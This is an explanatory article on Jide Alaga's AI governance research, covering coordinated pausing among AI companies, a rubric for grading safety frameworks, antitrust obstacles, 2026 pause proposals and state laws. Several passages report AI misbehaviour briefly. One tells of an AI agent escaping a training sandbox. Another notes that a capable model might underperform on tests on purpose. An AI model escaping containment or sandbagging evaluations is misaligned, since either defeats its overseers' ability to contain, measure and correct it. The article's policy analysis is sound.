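# Jide Alaga: career and research on AI safety frameworks and coordination

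## Who is Jide Alaga, and what has he worked on?

Jide Alaga researches AI governance, which is the study of how companies, governments and other institutions should handle the development and use of artificial intelligence. He has worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, and at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. His METR staff page still listed him as a member of policy staff in June 2026. His published work focuses on what an AI company should do, and what it should show to outsiders, when one of its models may be dangerous.

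Four works address parts of that question. The earliest is a scheme in which competing AI companies would pause certain work together when a test shows that one company's model has a dangerous ability. Alaga then helped write a rubric that outsiders can use to grade companies' safety policies. His later work includes a paper on what companies should compare a new model with when estimating the risk it adds, and STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of tests for dangerous abilities. All four have co-authors, so the views in them belong to the authors jointly.

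### Education and career

Alaga studied at the University of Toronto. GovAI's *Jide Alaga*, a profile from his time as a scholar there, lists a BA in political science and philosophy. METR mentions only political science, but it may have shortened the name of the degree. Neither organisation gives a graduation year.

Before becoming a researcher at GovAI, Alaga worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with an office in London. The group's main concern, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship*, is how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. Alaga studied risk management techniques for preventing the misuse of AI, a subject closer to present-day policy. The dates of his time there are not public.

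GovAI dates its work to 2016 and spun out of the University of Oxford in 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, it does research and gives advice to help governments and companies make better decisions about AI, and trains people for jobs in the field. Newcomers can spend three months in Oxford on a seasonal fellowship, working on a single project. The Research Scholar post is a one-year visiting position. Fellows can go on to become scholars, as did Lennart Heim, who studies the computing hardware behind AI and went from winter fellow to scholar to permanent researcher.

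Alaga may have taken the same route, as a winter fellow in 2023, but neither his profiles nor the annual report lists him as one. If he did hold the fellowship, it is unclear whether it came before or after his time at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The order of his longer posts is clearer, because GovAI's staff list of May 2024 describes him as a Research Scholar who was "previously" at the Center. The same report includes the pausing paper among GovAI's output for January 2023 to March 2024. He was still at GovAI in September 2024, or at least still used its email address, which *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives as his contact.

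By August 2025 he had moved to METR. A copy of METR's page *Jide Alaga* from 8 August describes him as a member of policy staff who works on companies' risk management policies, especially those that deal with national security threats. GovAI's team page from later that month gives the same job and lists him as a GovAI affiliate.

METR began as ARC Evals, an evaluation project inside the Alignment Research Center, and later became independent, according to *Emma Abele*, METR's page on an adviser who helped set it up. It is best known for measuring how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. But it also did much to popularise the written safety policies that Alaga had been grading at GovAI, so moving to METR kept him on the same subject.

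The policy job at METR is also his last known post. A METR page still listed him as staff on 19 June 2026, but the wording was exactly the same as in August 2025, so METR may not have updated the page in between.

The most recent evidence is GovAI's team page of 19 November 2026, which no longer lists Alaga as an affiliate and gives no reason. This does not show whether he is still at METR. There is no known account in his own words of why he entered the field.

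### Co-authors

Jonas Schuett wrote both the pausing paper and the rubric with Alaga. Schuett trained as a lawyer and led GovAI's work on risk management. Before that, he advised the UK government on AI regulation and interned with Google DeepMind's public policy team. GovAI listed him as a Senior Research Fellow in August 2025. In November 2026, its team page listed a Jonas Freund with the same title, but no Jonas Schuett. They are very probably the same person under a new surname, although GovAI does not confirm this there. Markus Anderljung, the rubric's third author, was on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office in 2022, was GovAI's head of policy in 2024, and is now a Principal Researcher at GovAI.

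STREAM's co-authors include Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti. Righetti was a Senior Research Fellow at GovAI in August 2025, the month Alaga first appears on METR's pages.

Michael Chen, Alaga's co-author on the risk comparisons paper, was also on METR's policy staff. He had earlier contributed to research on deception by AI systems and on hazardous knowledge in language models. He had left METR by August 2026, according to its page *Michael Chen*. He now advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services on frontier AI safety. His profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme, is also titled *Michael Chen* and lists critical safety incidents and sabotage by AI agents among his subjects.

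### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best existing ones, or more so. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Schuett and 22 others that GovAI highlights in its annual report, gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once it is in use, and it is difficult to stop the same abilities from spreading widely. Because a company cannot know in advance what a new model will be able to do, it has to test the model to find out.

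The relevant tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A result can guide a company's decisions only if someone has already worked out which results would be alarming and how the company would respond.

A safety framework is a company's written policy for keeping the severe risks of its frontier models acceptable. Alaga and colleagues point out that there is no universal standard for what is acceptable, and each developer sets the level for itself. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, which Alaga and colleagues define as risks that could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, though they concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

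They say a framework typically has four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. General risk management standards, such as ISO 31000, have the same four. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a company fears that its next model could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon.

Under risk identification, the company works out how the harm could occur, including who might misuse the model and at which step the model's help would matter. It also sets a threshold for the most risk it is prepared to accept.

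In risk assessment, the company gathers evidence about the threat. It chooses relevant evaluations and decides in advance how to interpret the results, for example by setting a score above which it will treat the model as having the dangerous ability. Ideally, the company would learn how much more a would-be attacker could do with the model than without it. Companies often try to find this out, but in 2024 Alaga and colleagues judged that efforts to connect test results to real-world abilities were still at an early stage. It is also not obvious what "without it" should mean now that many other AI models are available, a problem Alaga later took up with Chen.

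The next part, risk mitigation, sets out which safeguards the company must have at each level of risk. In the biological case, these might include filters that block certain requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Frameworks usually also have red lines, which require the company to pause if evaluations suggest that a model is approaching an unacceptable level of risk, and to work out how to make it safe before continuing. Similarly, the first version of OpenAI's framework required the company to add safeguards if a deployed model's capabilities rose above the level it labelled "Medium". Those safeguards had to bring the risk back down to "Medium".

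All of this depends on the company following its framework, and risk governance is meant to make that more likely. For instance, a framework may commit the company to monitoring its own compliance or sharing evaluation results with outsiders. It may also commit the company to having the evaluations probed for weaknesses, since passing a poor test doesn't show that a model is safe.

Alaga and colleagues suggest that a framework could include more than these contents. A company could assess the world into which it releases a model as well as the model itself, and could set numerical limits that combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It could also draw a separate red line for open-sourcing a model, which lets other people run and modify it.

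AI safety frameworks were about a year old when Alaga and his co-authors proposed a way to grade them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, another 13 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to produce frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR and the UK government had already published advice on what a framework should contain. A smaller developer, Magic, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, bringing the number of frameworks that met the rubric paper's definition to four.

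The number then grew quickly. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

The growing number of frameworks is weak evidence of safety, though. Many of their measures were voluntary, and companies had an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they did best at marking AI-made content, for example with watermarks, and worst at securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model. In many cases, the frameworks also did not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the real-world harm that might follow, a link that would justify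 where a red line is set.

Another limitation of a red line is that it binds only the company that drew it, and better drafting cannot change this. A developer that stops work on a dangerous model has no assurance that its competitors, who may be a few months from building something similar, will stop too.

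## Should AI companies pause together when one finds a dangerous capability?

In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever a frontier AI model fails a set of dangerous capability evaluations, its developer should pause certain work, and every other participating developer should pause similar work. They would resume only after an investigation and once their models met an agreed safety standard.

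Coordinated pausing differs from a general moratorium because labs stop only when a test result warrants it. Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training for six months. Alaga and Schuett wanted coordinated pauses to be rare because they are so disruptive.

### The five steps

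Suppose developer A is training a frontier model, developer B already sells access to a model of similar design, and developer C plans to start training one next month.

The first step is evaluation. A tests its model, or has an outside body test it, and finds that the model can guide someone with no scientific training through making a biological weapon.

A then pauses on its own, which means stopping four activities:

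- **Development.** A halts the training of this model and of similar ones, including fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts a model's behaviour.
- **Deployment.** A does not release any of these models.
- **Access.** If customers already use similar models, A restricts what they can do with them.
- **Publication of related research.** A holds back findings that could help others build a model with the same ability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether A should also stop doing the research.

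A company can't restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett say that participants in their pausing scheme should not open-source frontier models at all.

The third step involves A's competitors, B and C. A can write to them directly, announce the result publicly, or tell a third party that passes it on. B then restricts access to the model it sells, C postpones its training run, and both hold back related research. A company that makes a small speech transcription model carries on as normal because the scheme covers only frontier models.

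During the pause, A isolates the dangerous model and guards it more closely against theft. A tries to find out why the model failed, perhaps with an auditor's help, and then to make the model safer through further training. It also plans controls for any later release, such as offering the model to a few users first. B and C probably can't take part in A's investigation because of confidentiality and competition law, but they may need to make their own models safer.

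Finally, the developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the evaluations for this be more demanding and more varied than the original tests. B and C will probably want to restart before A does, so it matters who decides when to restart.

### Who runs the scheme?

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
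|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, though there is public pressure and whistleblowing | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

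Voluntary pausing was the closest to what companies were already doing in 2023. Developers would publish their test results before releasing a model, and outside researchers could then raise concerns and press them to pause. This needs no contract or new law. But a company may care more about revenue than criticism, and if it runs its own tests, it can, deliberately or not, run them so that its model passes.

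Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other and face penalties for breaking it. A company could still choose to pay the penalty and carry on, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue to make a breach too expensive. An early critic of the paper doubted that rivals would enforce the penalties, since they have little commercial reason to and might quietly drop them for fear of the antitrust authorities. The critic also saw a gap in both versions, because developers supply some models privately to individual clients, and the public and competitors may not know about those deals.

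With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body. The auditor runs the same tests on everyone's models, tells all the developers when a model fails, and gives permission to resume. It is likely to be less biased than a company testing its own product, and its access to the models lets it check, to some extent, that developers have paused. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do this. Developers might hesitate to give one organisation so much power, because a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

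A legal requirement should get the most compliance, and it is the only version that gives a democratically accountable body a role in the decision. However, laws take time to pass, companies may lobby to weaken them, and it is hard to define "dangerous capabilities" in a way that will still make sense in a few years.

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last and a pausing agreement just above it. They think the mutual auditor is close to the best balance between benefit to society and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require developers to test and pause. In the meantime, they recommend that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2023, require its members to commit to pausing.

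One weakness in their preference for a mutual auditor is that there may be several auditors. The early critic argued that auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market. Developers would then choose an auditor credible enough to satisfy outsiders but lenient enough to let them do what they want, and auditors would compete to be lenient.

Alaga and Schuett consider having several auditors, with everyone pausing if any auditor finds a failure. This would stop B from escaping a pause by hiring a lenient auditor after A's model fails. It would not help if the lenient auditor tested A's model, because then nobody would discover the danger. The critic also expected developers to sue over lost profits, which could make even a strict auditor reluctant to call a pause.

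### When is a capability dangerous enough?

Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold, the result that counts as a failure, to be very high because pausing is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. They leave the exact level to later research, along with the safety threshold for resuming. They had little to base a number on, because the only ready-made evaluations they knew of at the time tested for power-seeking, a model's efforts to gain power that its developers did not intend it to have.

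They also give no measure of which models are "similar", though they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. This gap may be as serious as the missing thresholds. B can go on selling its model while A pauses if the definition is narrow, and one failure could halt most of the industry if it is broad. B also can't tell whether its model resembles A's without knowing how A's was built, which A will not want to tell a competitor. An auditor with access to both models could compare them without passing on the details, which is another reason to favour the mutual auditor.

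Experts did support the general idea. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey, which Schuett had helped run, that asked 51 experts about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. 98% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly that these companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones.

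The second figure supports coordinated pausing less strongly than it may seem to. Respondents did not have to define "sufficiently", and they were endorsing what A does in the second step, not a pause by B and C because of A's model. Respondents also rated whether labs should scrutinise one another's work, which was among the least popular items in the survey, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2.

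### Would a joint pause do more good than harm?

Nobody had tried coordinated pausing, so Alaga and Schuett admit that their case for it rests on plausible arguments. They expect the main benefit to be time for safety research, which would be especially useful because researchers could study a real dangerous model instead of a toy one. A pause would also stop other developers from selling models that may have the same dangerous capability. And since one failed evaluation would pause every developer, each would have a reason to share safety methods with its rivals.

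Another early reader of the paper accepted that A should not release the model but asked why A should stop training it, since an unreleased model seemed to pose no risk. Alaga and Schuett answer that further training could make the model more dangerous, and that people could steal it, leak it or use it inside the company. A later incident supports their answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it.

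A pause in the United States could also help Chinese companies catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people were exaggerating this danger. They expected pauses to be too short to make much difference. They also thought that US export controls made it hard for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, and that those companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared trouble with the Chinese Communist Party.

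The third reason has weakened. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that by 2026, Chinese labs were only months behind US companies. They were keeping up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation also weakens the argument from export controls, since it lets a developer copy some of what a competitor used far more computing power to achieve. A pause of a few months would now use up much of the lead.

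However, a company that pauses also restricts access to its models, which would leave Chinese labs with less to distil. The objection is stronger than it was in 2023, but its strength depends on how long the pause lasts and whether Chinese developers take part.

Alaga and Schuett also thought the scheme was unlikely to create a false sense of security, because people who work on AI governance generally agree that no single measure is enough. That may be true of specialists, but it is less clear that politicians or the public would see a pause the same way.

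Two further objections concern cheating. Developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them safe. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping the test questions and parts of the method secret, and using long evaluations with human participants. A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest countering this with transparent evaluations and whistleblower protection, since the deception would require several teams to cooperate and any team member could expose it.

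These remedies conflict, because keeping a test secret makes it harder to game but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a failure was genuine. A mutual auditor could ease the conflict by keeping the questions from the developers while letting independent experts check its work. With voluntary pausing, there may be nobody who could do this.

Alaga and Schuett also worry that capabilities might jump when a pause ends, because developers could spend the pause improving their algorithms on smaller models and then combine those improvements with full computing power. The restrictions would therefore have to slow capabilities research as well as releases. This is difficult because some safety techniques, such as training a model on human feedback, also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause.

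### Would it be legal?

Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a major obstacle but left the detailed analysis to specialists. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, took up that analysis in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Felstead calls Alaga and Schuett's plan the "most developed pause proposal" and uses it to show how legal risk depends on a pause's design.

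Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are normally in this category, and a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to develop and sell fewer products.

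Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk, because a violation requires an agreement and a company that decides for itself to stop has not made one. The risk is much higher under a pausing agreement, in which competitors sign a contract to restrict what they supply.

The mutual auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement because the developers sign nothing with one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks an independent auditor using objective tests could help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The arrangement is still riskier than voluntary pausing, since developer A's failed test also takes developer B's product off the market, as it would under a direct agreement. Alaga and Schuett had guessed that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they declined to give a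 legal opinion. Felstead's analysis suggests this was too optimistic.

This problem is hard to design around. For a pause to work, B needs a firm commitment from A, notice when a model fails, a way to check that A has stopped, and some penalty if it hasn't. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vaguer arrangement would be safer in court but would give the companies less reason to trust one another.

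Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and an industry cannot defend itself by arguing otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are so catastrophic and threaten so many outsiders. But years of litigation and the prospect of paying three times the plaintiffs' losses might still deter a company that expected to win.

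A statute requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold would remove most of the problem, because B would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with A. This adds to Alaga and Schuett's case for legal requirements, which they based mainly on compliance and democratic accountability. Felstead doubts that Congress will act soon, and suggests that federal antitrust agencies could at least publish guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Guidance would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

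### Pause proposals in 2026

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Their main concern was AI that can design its own successors. They said a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett had proposed answers to all three but had not defined the thresholds.

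Favaro and Clark put more emphasis on verification between countries. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. Alaga and Schuett had suggested whistleblowers, auditors and pressure on cloud computing providers, but these would be much less effective against a foreign developer that had not joined the scheme.

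Support for a slowdown grew over the summer. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing down. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

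Less than a week later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company deciding to do so on its own. Felstead also sees the legal danger in agreements between competitors.

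The case relies heavily on public statements. Alaga and Schuett had advised developers to commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with one another. If a court can infer an agreement from public replies to an essay, following that advice protects developers less than it seemed to. But Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a violation, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show an agreement.

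Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This criticism resembles Alaga and Schuett's worry that leading companies could use pauses to hold back their rivals.

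On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that they argued for shared rules partly on the grounds that OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

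## How can outsiders grade a company's safety framework?

A company usually decides whether to pause based on its own safety framework, which sets the tests it runs and the results that would make it stop. In September 2024, a year after the pausing paper, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published a rubric for judging the quality of such frameworks. They wrote it for governments, academics and civil society because they thought companies should not "grade their own homework". The company that writes a framework also earns money from the models the framework might hold back.

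Alaga and colleagues hoped that grades would allow more nuanced comparisons between frameworks, show where each one needs work, and encourage companies to compete on safety. Grades are unlikely to encourage that competition unless customers, investors, staff or regulators act on them.

### What the graders look for

The rubric has seven criteria in three categories, and 21 indicators that help the grader choose a grade for each criterion. The questions below apply the criteria to the earlier example of a company that fears its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

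| Category | Criterion | Indicators | A question a grader could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | 3 | What evidence is there that the safeguards would stop a novice from getting useful help? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | 4 | If the tests understate the model's abilities, would anything else prevent the harm? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | 3 | Does the company have the biologists and security staff to do what it promises? |
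| Adherence | Compliance | 4 | Who checks that the company ran the tests before the release? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | 2 | Can the safety team delay a launch? |
| Assurance | Transparency | 3 | Can a reader tell exactly which test result would trigger a pause? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | 2 | Have independent experts examined the framework and the company's use of it? |

Effectiveness is how well the framework would reduce risk if the company did everything it promised. Credibility depends on whether each measure could plausibly lower risk, and whether data and expert opinion support that link. Robustness is how well the framework would still work if something went wrong. If the company believes that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80% on some test, acting at 60% leaves a safety margin. The company can also add a second safeguard in case the first fails, try to break both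 of them, and revise the framework as evidence comes in.

Even an excellent framework can make no difference to what a company does, so adherence has three criteria of its own. Feasibility covers how difficult the commitments are and whether the company has the skills and resources to meet them. A small company may sincerely promise to protect its model from a foreign intelligence service and still fail. Compliance covers the company's internal arrangements, such as a named owner for each commitment, incentives to keep it, and monitoring. Empowerment is narrower and covers whether the people responsible for safety have a budget and independence from the executives who want to launch.

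Assurance concerns whether outsiders have good reason to believe that a company's framework is effective and that the company follows it. A company could meet both conditions and still deserve an F for transparency because outsiders couldn't tell.

Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, two graders could agree on everything a framework would achieve and still grade its effectiveness differently.

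### Who gives the grades?

The rubric has six grades, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga and colleagues illustrate the grades with five hypothetical frameworks but do not grade a real one. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether two people using the rubric would give the same framework similar grades.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests three ways to apply its rubric. The simplest is a survey, in which each expert reads and grades a framework. Surveys are quick and can include many people, but the experts may understand "robustness" differently without realizing it.

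In a Delphi study, experts grade the framework over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's grades and reasons, usually without names, and can change their minds. This should clear up misunderstandings, though it takes longer, and the experts may converge on grades that are no more accurate than their first ones.

An audit gives an independent body access to the company's staff and internal documents. The auditor can find out whether the safety team can actually delay a launch, while outsiders answering a survey can only guess. But an audit costs more, needs the company's cooperation, and relies heavily on one organisation's judgement.

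The methods seem to work best in combination. An auditor is well placed to establish facts about compliance and empowerment. Grading credibility relies more on expert opinion, so a Delphi panel that has read the auditor's findings could do it better than the auditor alone.

### Can seven grades become one score?

Suppose an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0. A framework that gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria would average 25/7, or about 3.6 out of 5, which is between a C and a B. Yet this framework would not keep risk at an acceptable level, even though the company follows it to the letter and outsiders can confirm that it does.

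Multiplying the category scores avoids this result. The framework averages 0 for effectiveness, 5 for adherence and 5 for assurance, so its total is 0 × 5 × 5 = 0. It seems right that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. The same is true for adherence, since a good framework is useless if nobody follows it. It is less obviously right for assurance, because a secretive company might be managing its risks well. A zero for assurance means that outsiders have no grounds for trust, but the danger isn't necessarily high.

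A footnote in the rubric paper gives a formula that multiplies the categories and attaches a weight to each. In simplified notation:

score = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

The weights can't make some categories count for more than others. The formula equals w₁w₂w₃ × (effectiveness × adherence × assurance), so the weights multiply every framework's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

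An exponent, unlike a weight, can change how frameworks rank when their scores are multiplied. Suppose framework X scores 2 for effectiveness, 4 for adherence and 4 for assurance, while framework Y scores 3 for each. Multiplying gives 32 for X and 27 for Y. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles both totals, to 64 and 54, so X still ranks first. Squaring the effectiveness score instead gives X 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and Y 9 × 3 × 3 = 81, so Y ranks first.

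Even with exponents, the product depends on where the scale starts. If an F were worth 1 point and an A were worth 6, the framework in the first example would score 36 out of 216 instead of zero. Publishing all seven grades is safer and lets readers see where the F is.

### Does anyone know enough to give an A?

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations of the rubric, including that its criteria are hard to measure objectively and may not be exhaustive. Judging the criteria also takes expertise in AI safety, and graders may find it hard to tell six tiers apart.

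Better graders and clearer criteria would help with those problems, but not much with an objection to the frameworks themselves that Collman, Rogero and Brewer raised in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, but the authors speak only for themselves. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

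A typical framework lists the dangers the company can foresee, with a test and safeguards for each. Collman and colleagues argue that such a list justifies going ahead only if the company can also estimate how likely it is to have overlooked a danger, how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, and how often its safeguards fail. It could then estimate the total remaining risk and compare it with the most it will accept. None of the five frameworks included a process for producing such estimates.

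They compare the problem to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting them, and takes precautions against the ones they can't detect yet. Collman and colleagues found that most of the frameworks included attempts to avoid detectable risks, some included a start on improving detection, and precautions against undetected risks were largely absent.

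Tests are a weak point because it is hard to notice when they miss something a model can do. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a later user may get it to do more. A capable model might also underperform on purpose. The model's true ability could be higher than its score, in which case a company that treats the score as a maximum will add its safeguards too late.

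Collman and colleagues take one of their examples from Anthropic's framework. The company said that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to include it in its commitments. Elsewhere, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it left untested posed a substantial risk. They see persuasion as an obvious counterexample.

Collman and colleagues want AI companies to give a number even if it would be a guess, because others could then criticise it. They point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. This is a good argument when there is some evidence about a risk. For dangers nobody has thought of, a precise figure could create the same false confidence that they object to. But a company could give a wide range or admit that it has no basis for an estimate, and either would tell the public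 more than most frameworks did.

The rubric partly accounts for the objection by giving frameworks credit, under robustness, for safety margins and backup safeguards, which offer some protection against unforeseen dangers. But a grader who fully accepts the objection would have to give every current framework a very low grade for credibility. The rubric would then be no use for comparing frameworks on that criterion, which matters most, though graders could still use it to judge which companies keep their promises.

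### How have real frameworks scored?

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A study from the same month scored all 12.

The researchers scored frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of them did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

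Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to improve. Still, a company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing provision for each criterion.

The study also supports part of Collman and colleagues' argument. No company published probability or severity scores for its threat scenarios, and none scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk.

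However, the researchers mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could get a high mark for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. In the terms of Alaga and colleagues' rubric, the study measured transparency more than credibility. The researchers' group had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

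The scores also could not measure whether companies did what they had written. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests. The final version omitted those thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead averaged letter grades from seven outside experts. The experts received evidence about nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Safety frameworks were one of six areas.

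Five companies appear in both exercises:

| Company | December 2025 study | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The order is almost the same, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the index's indicators for frameworks, which come from the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, cover the same four areas of risk management as the study. Anthropic had also replaced its framework between the two assessments, so they graded different versions of it.

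The other four companies in the index had no published framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, with some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. The letter grades alone don't show why these two scored only slightly below xAI, which had written a framework.

Many of the experts' criticisms would fall under the empowerment criterion in Alaga and colleagues' rubric. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The experts also complained that few thresholds were numerical and that companies had weakened their promises to pause, in some cases by making those promises depend on what competitors do.

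The index averages grades from six areas, so its overall grades have the problem with averages described above. Meta received a D+ overall despite an F for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Multiplying the grades instead would be too harsh, because six of the nine companies got an F in that area. They would all score at or near zero, which would make them hard to tell apart.

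Neither exercise applies the rubric. The December study's criteria come from another paper on risk management, and the index's discussion of related work does not mention the rubric. Outside experts give letter grades in both the index and the survey that Alaga and colleagues proposed, but this format is too common to be evidence of influence.

### What does the law require?

Alaga and colleagues expected that frameworks might become part of regulation, and this has happened in several US states. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. It also requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

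New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

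These laws help most with transparency, compliance and external scrutiny, but effectiveness is harder to legislate. A company could set thresholds so high that no model will ever cross them. If auditors check only whether the company followed its framework, it would pass, much like the framework that averaged 3.6. An auditor with a broader mandate would find the rubric useful because its first two criteria assess whether the commitments are worth keeping.

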